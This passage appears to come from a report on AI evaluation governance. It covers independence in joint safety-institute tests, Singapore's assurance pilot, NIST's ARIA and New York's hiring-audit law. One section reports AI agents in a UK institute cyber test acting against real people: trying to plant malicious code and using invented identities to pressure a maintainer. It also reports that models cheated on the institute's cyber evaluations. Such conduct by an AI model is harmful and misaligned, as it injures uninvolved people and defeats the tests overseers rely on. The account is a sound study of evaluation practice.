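An institute can have a say in a shared test without having the means to run one. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied this difference in the three joint exercises and in twelve African projects. They call an evaluation independent only if the evaluators can form and publish their own judgement without undue influence from the developer, or from whoever supplies the computers and the access to models. Their framework has four dimensions:

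- power, which combines design authority (who decides what to test and how to score it) with infrastructure authority (who controls the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs);
- access, meaning the terms on which evaluators can use those resources, for how long, and whether anyone can withdraw them;
- adequacy, meaning whether the test is rigorous enough for its purpose and suits the place where people will use the AI system;
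- independence, meaning whether the evaluators could choose a target, run the test, publish the result and carry on without anyone else's approval.

Kenya's part in the agent exercise shows why the two kinds of authority need to be distinguished. The Kenyan institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Singapore then ran them on its own platform, with its own scoring rules. Kenya influenced what the exercise tested, but the published reports don't show that it could have repeated the test on a newer model or replaced a judge that misread Kiswahili.

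Adan and colleagues made one record for each institute in each exercise. There are 29 records because the United States did not take part in the third exercise. Singapore and the UK have a recorded role in all three exercises, and the other eight members in two. The table groups the members by how often they ran models.

| Exercises in which they ran models | Members | Exercises they led | Exercises they led or designed new parts for |
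|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Singapore and the UK | Three each | Three each |
| Two | Australia | None | Two |
| One | Japan and the US | One each | One each |
| One | France | None | Two |
| One | South Korea | None | One |
| One | EU AI Office | None | None |
| None | Kenya | None | One |
| None | Canada | None | None |

The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no record of running any. Canada translated and reviewed the Cantonese and Farsi material and helped analyse the cybersecurity results, a role similar to Kenya's for Kiswahili. Since Canada is a rich country, national income alone doesn't explain who ran the models.

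It is unclear from the records whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run models or had agreed to specialise. Reports may also describe the work of the institutes that led an exercise more fully than that of the others. Seven of the 29 records are effectively blank because the pilot report names only the three institutes that led the pilot. Most of the tested models were open-weight, so no developer could have stopped Kenya from running them. If anything held Kenya back, it was more likely money, staff or the agreed division of work.

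Adan and colleagues also observe that automated scoring worked worst in the languages of participants with the least control over it, though they don't claim that one caused the other. The second exercise gives a reason for caution, because the judge did worst in Japanese even though Japan co-led the exercise and ran its own tests, and Kiswahili was not among the six languages where disagreement exceeded 5%.

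### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched for African evaluation projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025. They examined 47 candidates closely and kept twelve, two of which are Kenya's parts in the joint exercises.

| Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the resources | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others | Others | Multilingual joint exercise; Georgia Tech study of medical models; Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound | None in the joint exercise; not assessed in the other two |
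| Shared | Others | Kenya's part in the agent exercise | Minimal |
| African teams | Others | Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, three benchmarks for African languages | Partial |
| African teams | Nobody, as the teams ran no models | Kenyan critique of a medical benchmark; Rwandan-led review of AI in universities | Over their own analysis only |
| African teams | Partly African | Lelapa AI's language model InkubaLM | Partial |
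| African teams | African teams | Sunbird AI's speech recognition study; SAfriSenti, on sentiment in tweets | High |

The Uhura team translated two English benchmarks into six African languages and tested commercial models with free credits from OpenAI, where several co-authors worked. The team chose what to publish, but could not have continued if the companies had withdrawn access. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used a foundation grant to pay for about twenty hours of computing on high-end chips. No company could stop its work by withdrawing access, but the grant will run out.

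Among the twelve projects, none that controlled only its design had more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, since they count being able to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Some of the coding is also debatable. They say that free credits from a provider count as partial control, and code InkubaLM that way, but code Uhura's resources as external. Uhura tested models that only their owners could run, which may justify the difference.

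The projects also show that computing power is not always the obstacle. The Barcelona team used a single ordinary graphics card, while hospitals in five African countries supplied scans but had no part in the analysis. None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documented all the operating conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum, an evaluators' body, set as a minimum in 2025.

Adan and colleagues want every participant in a joint exercise to lead at least one part of it, run models directly and keep the tools it helped to build. This would make the institutes' results harder to compare, because they were comparable thanks to a single platform and set of instructions. A first step that preserves more of this comparability would be to keep the central run and give each institute what it needs to repeat the test afterwards.

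### Who should write the tests

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, compare four arrangements for writing evaluations:

- A government institute writes them itself. This protects classified information and keeps AI companies at a distance, but it is expensive and does little to help outside evaluators grow.
- The institute writes them with experts it hires, which adds specialist knowledge along with the work of coordination.
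- Institutes or AI companies fund outside organisations to write them independently. This leaves room for experiment but makes quality harder to control.
- AI companies write them. They have the skills and the access, and an interest in a favourable result.

The paper mentions nine criteria for choosing who should write an evaluation, but lists only eight. Four concern the risk: the specialist knowledge needed, whether the work involves classified information, how urgent it is, and how far the writer's incentives favour preventing the harm. The other four concern the method: access to the model, cost, technical skill, and how easily a public body could verify that the evaluation works. Officials would first use the criteria to identify who could write the evaluation, then choose the most suitable candidate.

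Thurnherr and colleagues would have government test whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because that test may require secret information and deep access to the model. Testing whether a model helps a novice use published information requires expertise but probably no secrets, so they would fund several outside organisations to do it, and perhaps also oblige AI companies to write tests that others can verify. Some of the fifteen authors work for outside evaluators and so have an interest in such organisations being funded.

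They also suggest that institutes in countries with leading AI companies could write and run the most critical evaluations on behalf of the others. Adan and colleagues worry about this kind of specialisation. It makes sense for tests involving dangerous pathogens, where fewer people should handle the material, but much less sense for tests for fraud in Kiswahili, which involve no state secrets and depend on local knowledge.

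### Testing for developers and governments

National institutes also test models before developers release them. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and late that year they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Such tests let outsiders attack a developer's safeguards while there is still time to fix them, and they show governments what new models can do. The British institute has pointed out that state evaluators can draw on national security information. The two institutes also assess models that are already available. In July 2026 they reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

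UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, whereas the EU AI Office has legal powers over developers. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made further agreements in May 2026. CAISI has released draft guidance on automated benchmarks for public comment, but the federal framework for testing new models has not been published. Outsiders therefore cannot check which results would count against a release or who reviews the testers' work.

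### An evaluator's duty of care

In July 2026 the British institute tested seven models on a hacking challenge in simulated networks, in 122 runs. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), in ten of those runs an agent took action against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

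The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. The agents therefore did not break out of a sealed environment. The institute had a sound reason for this setup, since a test with every safeguard on may underestimate what a skilled attacker could do. In the 2025 exercise, the institutes had tested for fraud and leaks with simulated tools, which kept the agents away from the real world. Those tasks were less realistic, and some agents appeared to notice. But the people the agents approached in 2026 had not agreed to take part, and they bore some of the risk of the more realistic test.

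UK AISI says that it did not anticipate agents targeting real people, and that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. It did have some warning, because on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, it had published a finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is very different from deceiving strangers, but the finding was a good reason to watch the agents as they worked. The institute had no monitoring designed for that, and its general security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 28 July. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. The legal news service Out-Law reported that the institute also had not told the agents what they must not do online.

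The institute stopped every run within an hour of learning about the incident, contacted the people and organisations affected, and published an account that is frank about its own failings. It has promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made so far and the work that remained. It also said it intended to have METR, an independent evaluation organisation, review the incident, but the two had not yet agreed what the review would cover when the institute published its report.

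## Testing AI where it is used: Singapore's assurance pilot and the American ARIA programme

A hospital that wants AI summaries of its medical reports has to connect a model to those reports, write instructions for it and pass the summaries to a doctor. Besides the model's test scores, the hospital needs to know how often the whole application makes the mistakes that matter in its work, whether doctors notice them, and what changes once people depend on the application.

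Two government programmes have tried to produce this kind of evidence. Singapore's programme tested applications, most of which organisations were already using, while the American one watched people use chatbots built for specific tasks.

### Singapore's pairs of deployers and testers

Singapore, which also ran much of the AI safety institutes' joint testing, launched its Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), organised the pilot. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists 17 deployers and 16 specialist testing firms, about half of them based in Singapore. Fifteen of the firms tested an application and one gave advice. Five of the deployers were really vendors whose business customers would use the product.

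An outside firm had to test the application, not only the model inside it. The application had to be live or about to go live, and the tests had to be technical, which excluded reviews of a company's procedures. Nine applications were in full production, seven were open to a limited group and one was still in testing.

Each deployer began by naming the risks that worried it most. Inaccuracy was the most common, named in 15 cases, followed by harmful content and breaches of rules specific to the use, with nine cases each. Such rules can make a harmless-looking product risky. Kalkar and colleagues used drafting emails as their example of a low-risk use, but the bank Standard Chartered had an application that drafted emails to wealthy clients, and a careless draft could break the rules on investment advice. The consulting firm PwC therefore measured how often the drafts invented or contradicted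 facts, and how much they varied when the input stayed the same.

Another pair tested a tool for screening job candidates. The vendor, MIND Interview, was most concerned about unfair bias, so the tester, Fairly, compared outcomes by sex, race and the two combined. As with pymetrics, an employer that buys the tool would still need the rates for its own applicants.

### Right answers from wrong facts

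Changi General Hospital had an application that read reports of colonoscopies and tissue samples, summarised them and recommended a follow-up schedule under American medical guidelines. The hospital already scored the summaries with a popular open-source tool, but doubted that the scores matched a specialist's judgement.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how SoftServe, a consulting firm, replaced the single score with separate checks. SoftServe used about 100 anonymised reports for which the hospital's specialists had recorded the correct answers. The first check compared eight facts extracted by the application, such as the number and size of polyps, with the specialists' answers, and the second compared the recommendations. SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as a short computer program to check whether each recommendation followed from the extracted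 facts.

Sometimes the recommendation was right even though a fact was wrong, because several findings can lead to the same follow-up schedule. Testing only the recommendation would have missed these errors, and the same misreading could lead to a wrong recommendation for another patient. The exercise also exposed faults in the test, because SoftServe's program had left out a few unusual cases.

The testing took the two teams about 30 hours. The accuracy figures are confidential, but even a perfect score on 100 reports would not be enough to confidently rule out an error rate just below 3%. An application that gets 3% of reports wrong has about a 5% chance (0.97 to the power of 100) of making no errors on 100 randomly chosen reports. A perfect score on 1,000 reports, a number that the case study mentions as a possible target, would lower that limit to about 0.3%, but busy specialists would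 have to label ten times as many reports.

### Two tests of an airport chatbot

Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions about matters such as check-in, shops and transport. Two firms tested it for opposite faults, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025). PRISM Eval, a Paris firm, tried to make it produce harmful content in six categories, including hate speech and help with illegal activities. Its software sent about 27,000 hostile prompts and adapted them as it went. A language model scored each answer from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information), and PRISM Eval counted a score of 3 or more as a successful attack.

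The software reports how many steps an attacker needs on average to get a harmful answer. There is no agreed number of steps that makes a public chatbot robust enough, so the airport had to judge the result by its own expectations. PRISM Eval also compared AskMax with plain language models, but these lack the chatbot's filters and its store of airport information.

Guardrails AI, a San Francisco firm, simulated ordinary travellers in about 100 conversations on each topic. It looked for toxic language, false statements and refusals to answer questions that the chatbot had the information to answer. To find false statements, an automated judge split each reply into claims and looked for support for them in the airport's documents. The firm adjusted its judges three or four times before they matched the criteria it had discussed with the airport. Its staff then checked a sample by hand.

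The two tests belong together because a chatbot that refused every awkward question would do very well against PRISM Eval's attacks but be useless to a passenger with an unusual problem. PRISM Eval's part took about 50 hours of its own staff's time, 50 hours of the airport's, and about a week for the chatbot's developer to connect the two systems. The case study gives no hours for Guardrails AI's part.

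### What the pilot published, and what it kept private

Many of the pairs spent 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few spent hundreds. Most ran only a few hundred test cases. Thirteen of the 17 pairs reported difficulty finding or creating suitable test data, the most common problem. Standard benchmarks were little help with risks such as wrong answers about a company's own documents, because no benchmark contains those documents.

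The AI Verify Foundation advises deployers to choose which risks to test based on context, budget for making test data, check intermediate steps as SoftServe did, and compare automated judges with human experts before relying on them. Testers used language models as judges in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases (the report's text and table give different figures). Such judges made errors in the institutes' joint exercises, which is a good reason to check them against human experts first.

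A guest article in the report, by a co-founder of Guardrails AI, greatly understates how much testing is needed to catch rare failures. The co-founder writes that about 10,000 prompts give 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts. If each prompt carries the same independent risk, 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure even once. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000.

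IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results, and the published case studies describe methods and general lessons. This probably made it easier to recruit companies. It also means that patients and prospective customers cannot find out how well any application did, and researchers cannot check whether testing improved the applications. The pilot's evidence helped the deployers and, through the lessons on method, the testing industry.

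The foundation turned the pilot into a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. By May 2026 the pilot and its successor had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The latest group included a chatbot for junior doctors at Changi General Hospital and a job-matching tool from the recruitment site Jobstreet. The sandbox has kept the pilot's confidentiality rule, under which the foundation passes results to a regulator only if a participant asks and the regulator agrees.

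The pilot also contributed to a voluntary guide, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which drew comments from more than 60 companies. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks covered in the draft: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. The list omits unfair bias, the main risk for a hiring tool. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). The AI Verify Foundation has since begun to accredit testing firms, and announced the first group in *Launch of the AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. The accreditation criteria include a firm's technical competence, its finances and a commitment to do business in Singapore. That last requirement serves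 industrial policy more than the quality of testing.

### ARIA: three ways of testing the same chatbot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specialises in measurement, designed its programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), to include people who were simply using a chatbot. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The pilot used three everyday scenarios. In the full report, NIST (2025) explains that each stands in for a more serious risk:

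- In TV Spoilers, the chatbot discusses a series without giving away the plot. Spoilers represent information that a system should protect, such as personal data or dangerous knowledge.
- In Meal Planner, it suggests food that fits the user's diet. Ignoring an allergy represents the risks of personalised AI, including harmful bias.
- In Pathfinder, it helps to plan a trip. An invented landmark represents false information that a system states with confidence.

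Every scenario had three levels of testing. According to NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document*, model testing is meant to confirm what an application can do, red teaming to provoke failures, and field testing to find good and bad effects in regular use. For model testing, an engineer typically ran a fixed script. The Meal Planner script had eight prompts, nearly all asking for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, with variations for a vegetarian, a nut allergy or a budget of $50. Red teamers tried to break the rules, for example by getting driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers chatted until they had what they wanted and then filled in a questionnaire.

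Annotators also read the conversations and recorded a violation if the chatbot revealed something it should have withheld or withheld something it was allowed to share.

### How ARIA combines the scores

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain the scoring, which they call a measurement tree. It works from single answers up to one number:

1. Convert every questionnaire answer and annotation to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk.
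2. Combine the responses to each question, usually by taking the mean, though field testing sometimes uses the median.
3. Combine the questions into one score from the annotators and one from the testers.
4. Take the mean of those two scores to get the score for the level. Model testing has only the annotators' score.
5. Take the highest of the three levels as the overall score.

For the travel planner, for instance, the field-test annotators gave a score of 3.06 and the field testers gave 1.67, which averaged 2.36 for field testing. The planner's overall score was 2.88, which came from red teaming. NIST published results for three of the seven applications.

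| Score for validity and reliability risk | Travel planner | TV assistant | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (the highest of the three) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each column describes a different application doing a different task, so the table cannot show which model is best. Greenberg and colleagues also declined to rank the models because they had not yet measured the uncertainty in the scores.

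Taking the highest of the three levels' scores is cautious, since a good result at one level cannot offset a bad one at another. But it also means the weakest evidence can determine the score. The meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from model testing, where the samples were small. People who used the meal planner for their own purposes gave it 2.03, and a simple average of the three levels would have been 4.16. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators saw, that the application may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the script was a poor imitation of real meal planning. The pilot's results cannot show which explanation is right.

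The TV assistant got its worst score in field testing. Users rated it 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying, but 0 for revealing spoilers. These ratings are consistent with a chatbot that avoids spoilers by saying very little. A red team looking only for leaks would have missed this weakness, so the result supports including ordinary users in testing, though it comes from only a handful of them.

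The pilot had 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. According to its programme description, NIST intended field testing to draw on a large number of human interactions, but 19 people are too few to show whether an application serves some groups worse than others. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations. The annotations were spread very unevenly between topics, and only 65 concerned the quality of the content. On one item in that category, superfluous information, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, which suggests that the item barely distinguished between them.

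Deciding what counts as a violation was difficult too. Annotators whose judgements NIST had calibrated found violations in 49 of 267 cases (18%). In the uncalibrated set, annotators found violations in 185 conversations and none in 445, and could not decide on another 111. Violations made up 29% of the cases they did decide. The two sets may contain different conversations, so calibration may not explain the whole difference.

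NIST said in its November 2025 report that it planned to design the questionnaires and annotations together, give some indicators more weight and measure uncertainty. In June 2026, the programme's web page, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, still listed only material from the first pilot. The absence of second-round results there is weak evidence that work has stopped.

### Effects that appear after the conversation ends

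ARIA's questionnaire asked field testers whether they trusted the application and whether they would really cook the meal or take the trip. The published scores did not include these answers. They come closest to what *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls second-order effects, meaning the longer-term results of using AI, such as changes in how people work. First-order effects are properties of the output, such as accuracy, and third-order effects are broader changes in society.

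Employers and governments are often most interested in second-order effects, which benchmarks of isolated answers do not measure. Schwartz and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators must study people using AI in a particular setting. The evaluators would first agree on the problem and the goal with the people affected, then use red teaming to find possible failures and field testing to see to what extent these occur in regular use.

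The point about benchmarks is convincing, and ARIA's TV assistant illustrates it. It is less certain that field testing can fill the gap. A questionnaire at the end of a session records what people intend to do, but a loss of skill among staff may take months to appear. An evaluator also has to know what would have happened without the AI. If a team's work improves after it adopts an assistant, the cause might be the assistant, a new manager or a quieter season. *Reality Check* is a position paper with no field results of its own, and two of its authors, Reva Schwartz and Gabriella Waters, helped design ARIA.

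### Public agencies as evaluators of their own AI

Randomised trials test cause directly, and public agencies are well placed to run them. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) recommends that agencies match the method to the risk and combine four kinds of evidence: pilots before full use, randomised trials, quality assurance and continuing measurement of performance. A benefits office, for example, could give an AI tool to a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers and compare the two halves on errors, time per case and successful appeals. If the tool passed, staff could keep checking a random sample of decisions to see whether its performance was declining.

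Ho and colleagues at Stanford University argue that American agencies need little new law for this, because existing rules on performance, evidence and procurement already give them the authority. In 2025 the White House budget office also told agencies that, for high-impact uses of AI, they must test a system in realistic conditions before deploying it, assess its expected benefits and risks, and monitor it afterwards. The task is large, since federal agencies reported 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, more than twice as many as the year before.

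Private buyers have no such duty, and a contract can even forbid them to evaluate the product. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly signed a licence prohibiting any "test or review" of an AI product. The vendor dropped the restriction after last-minute negotiations. A federal agency could hardly accept such a clause for a high-stakes system, because its contracts must allow it to test.

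The instructions are weaker on independence. They require a reviewer who did not write the impact assessment, but that reviewer works for the same agency, which may have put money and its reputation behind the system. Ho and colleagues identify independence and resources as the two main obstacles. Trials also have limits, because caseworkers in the two groups may share tips and the vendor may update the model halfway through.

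### Examining how an organisation built the system

Testing shows what an application does, but often not why the organisation let a fault through. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) therefore presents a prototype for examining both a system's results and the process behind them. Singapore's pilot had excluded that process. The prototype has four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for each of those people, a rubric for comparing the organisation's practice with good practice, and a template for the final report. The interviews include managers, users and people affected by the system, as well as engineers.

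The researchers tried the prototype on a tool that labels business documents in a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed six experts. They report that the method worked in both organisations and found problems specific to each system. This is early evidence, since the people who designed the method also applied it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that a better process leads to better outcomes. Showing this would take long studies in many organisations.

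### Cost, and whether findings carry over

A sceptic could reasonably object that this testing yields knowledge about only one application in one place. The hours spent in Singapore look modest, but they understate the cost because test sizes were small and participants did not consistently report what they spent on computing. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* recommends testing throughout a system's life, which would multiply that cost.

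For an application that summarises medical reports, 30 hours is still a short time to spend, and so is 300. There is also a cheaper step between a laboratory test and a trial on the public. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes a British scheme for medical AI in which evaluators ran products alongside doctors on anonymised patient data but did not use the output to make decisions about patients. They could see how the AI fitted into the clinic's routine without exposing patients to its mistakes, although doctors who cannot act on the output may not treat it as they would in normal use.

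The objection about transfer is right about scores, which hold only within their evaluation boundary. ARIA tried to avoid this problem by using scenarios that represent wider risks, but nobody has shown that a chatbot that doesn't reveal the end of a television series will also protect a medical record. Methods transfer better than scores, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which reviews the ARIA pilot and a similar exercise in Singapore, argues that many countries could adopt public red teaming.

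Another hospital that follows the same American guidelines could save work by reusing SoftServe's program from the colonoscopy test, once somebody had added the missing cases. It would still need its own specialists to label a new set of reports, because its doctors may use different abbreviations and describe findings differently.

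## New York City's hiring-algorithm law: compulsory audits without accredited auditors

The companies in Singapore's pilot and in ARIA volunteered for testing, but since July 2023 New York City has required testing of certain software that employers rely on to choose staff. The city passed the requirement, Local Law 144, in late 2021. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law depends on applicants reading the published results and avoiding employers with biased tools, which in theory gives employers a reason to buy fairer ones.

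An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer hires the auditor, and must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates beforehand that it will use the tool. Candidates may ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer need not offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the rules and enforces them. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, although the law doesn't make clear whether violations are counted by tool, job posting or applicant.

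The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, this happens in three situations:

- the employer relies on the software's score or ranking alone;
- the employer gives the score more weight than any other criterion;
- the employer uses the score to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

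Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses the software. If one employer ranks applicants by a score and another gives the same score equal weight with an interview, only the first needs an audit.

### Calculating the impact ratio

The rules DCWP (2023) adopted require the auditor to calculate each group's selection rate, the share of the group that the tool selects, and divide it by the highest rate among the groups to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants in one group and 30 of 100 in another, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and the second group's impact ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

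A ratio of 0.6 is well below the federal four-fifths guideline and could prompt a federal investigation. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied and may keep using the tool.

When a tool gives each applicant a score instead of selecting anyone, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call this unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in each of two groups score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. The employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them come from the first group. The interview rates are 0.16 and 0.04, a ratio of 0.25, but the published figure is still 1.

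The ratio also doesn't measure how well a tool identifies good workers. A tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 in a large sample. A low ratio doesn't prove that the tool treats equally qualified people differently, because the calculation ignores qualifications. The required audit doesn't cover age, disability, or the recruiters who act on the tool's output. An applicant who reads a poor result can't tell whether a human reviewer would be fairer.

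### Few audits, and no way to count the violations

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

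These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit may not use such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or may have posted the report somewhere obscure. It may also have never heard of the law, or have hidden an audit with a bad result. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart. Missing notices are just as ambiguous, since employers may send them directly to applicants and the students did not apply for any jobs.

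Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether the absence of an audit is a violation. Nobody knows how many employers use covered tools, so nobody can calculate the share that comply. For the same reason, researchers cannot use the published audits to find out whether the law has reduced discrimination.

The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, so the law may have changed some hiring without producing an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and compliance may differ in lower-paid work.

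The published results were mostly favourable, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Selective publication could explain this, because an employer that posts a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed a report with low ratios before the students began their search, although it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

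### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, later collected a larger set of 116 audits by 11 auditors, published between July 2023 and November 2024. Of these, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier finding than it seems to, because the reports that Wright and colleagues studied contained about 30 ratios each, and nine low ratios scattered at random among 386 would put at least one in about half of them.

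Many of the ratios are uncertain because some applicants had not stated their race or sex, a problem that affected 83% of the audits. For example, if a tool selected 50 of 100 applicants in one group and 40 of 100 in another, the second group's ratio is 0.8. But suppose there were also 20 applicants whose group is unknown. If all 20 belong to the second group and the tool rejected them all, that group's selection rate is 40 out of 120 and its ratio falls to 0.67. If the tool selected all 20, the rate is 60 out of 120 and the ratio rises to 1.

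Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that assuming every unknown applicant belongs to one group is extreme. When they instead spread the unknown applicants across the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

The rules also let an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool. As with pymetrics, a pooled average can conceal jobs that fail the four-fifths test. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

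When there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data, as about 16% of the reports did. In some audits, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the resulting ratios describe the generator and not the hiring tool. Auditors also disagreed about the basic calculation. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the rate of the most-selected group, as the rules require.

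### What auditors said about their work

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, held in the second half of 2023, that help explain some of these faults. Most of the interviewees approved of the law's aims but thought it a poor way to achieve them. One compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others.

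Access to data was a major difficulty for several auditors. The law binds the employer, but the software vendor often controls the records, and confidentiality agreements between the two made them harder to get. One client had no record of its applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male. Auditors also described colleagues inferring race or sex from names, which the rules forbid. One interviewee said the guidance on sampling was so loose that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick records that gave excellent results.

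The rules leave much of the audit to the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules don't specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

The interviewees also criticised the phrase "substantially assist", which one said created "huge loopholes". Civil society groups had asked the city to remove it for this reason during the consultation, while industry groups wanted to keep it. Auditors have a commercial interest in a law that covers more employers, so their complaint deserves somewhat less weight. But it fits the replies that Wright and colleagues received from employers, who have an interest in a law that covers fewer of them.

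The law requires an auditor to have no financial stake in the employer or the tool, but it does not require training, accreditation or adherence to a professional standard. New York has no equivalent of California's registry of AI auditors. The interviewees' work fell into four roles: preparing a company for an audit, carrying out the audit, advising on how to fix problems, and certifying that somebody else had audited properly. Some interviewees combined several roles. Others thought that giving advice was incompatible with independence, and two of them refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice. US federal law is stricter with financial auditors and bars them from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Under Local Law 144, some employers had used their own staff as auditors, arguing that another department counted as independent.

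The interviews took place in the law's first months, when practice was still unsettled. They also showed that some clients had begun to document their software and discuss how they used it, a benefit the published ratios don't capture.

### The state checks the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. It found the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors who reviewed the same companies found at least 17 potential problems.

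Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell and the ACLU. Their firm, DCI, carries out audits under the law and would gain from stricter enforcement. The 17 potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. The comparison is therefore good evidence that DCWP examined published audits poorly, but it does not cover the much larger number of employers that published none.

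DCWP had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When state auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying. Even with a working hotline, applicants who receive no notice have little reason to suspect that software made the decision.

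In its response, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and another in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, check whether employers renew their audits each year and consult the city's technology office, whose expertise it had largely ignored. It would not commit to searching for violations without a complaint, finding out why complaints were so rare, or fully investigating the problems the state had identified.

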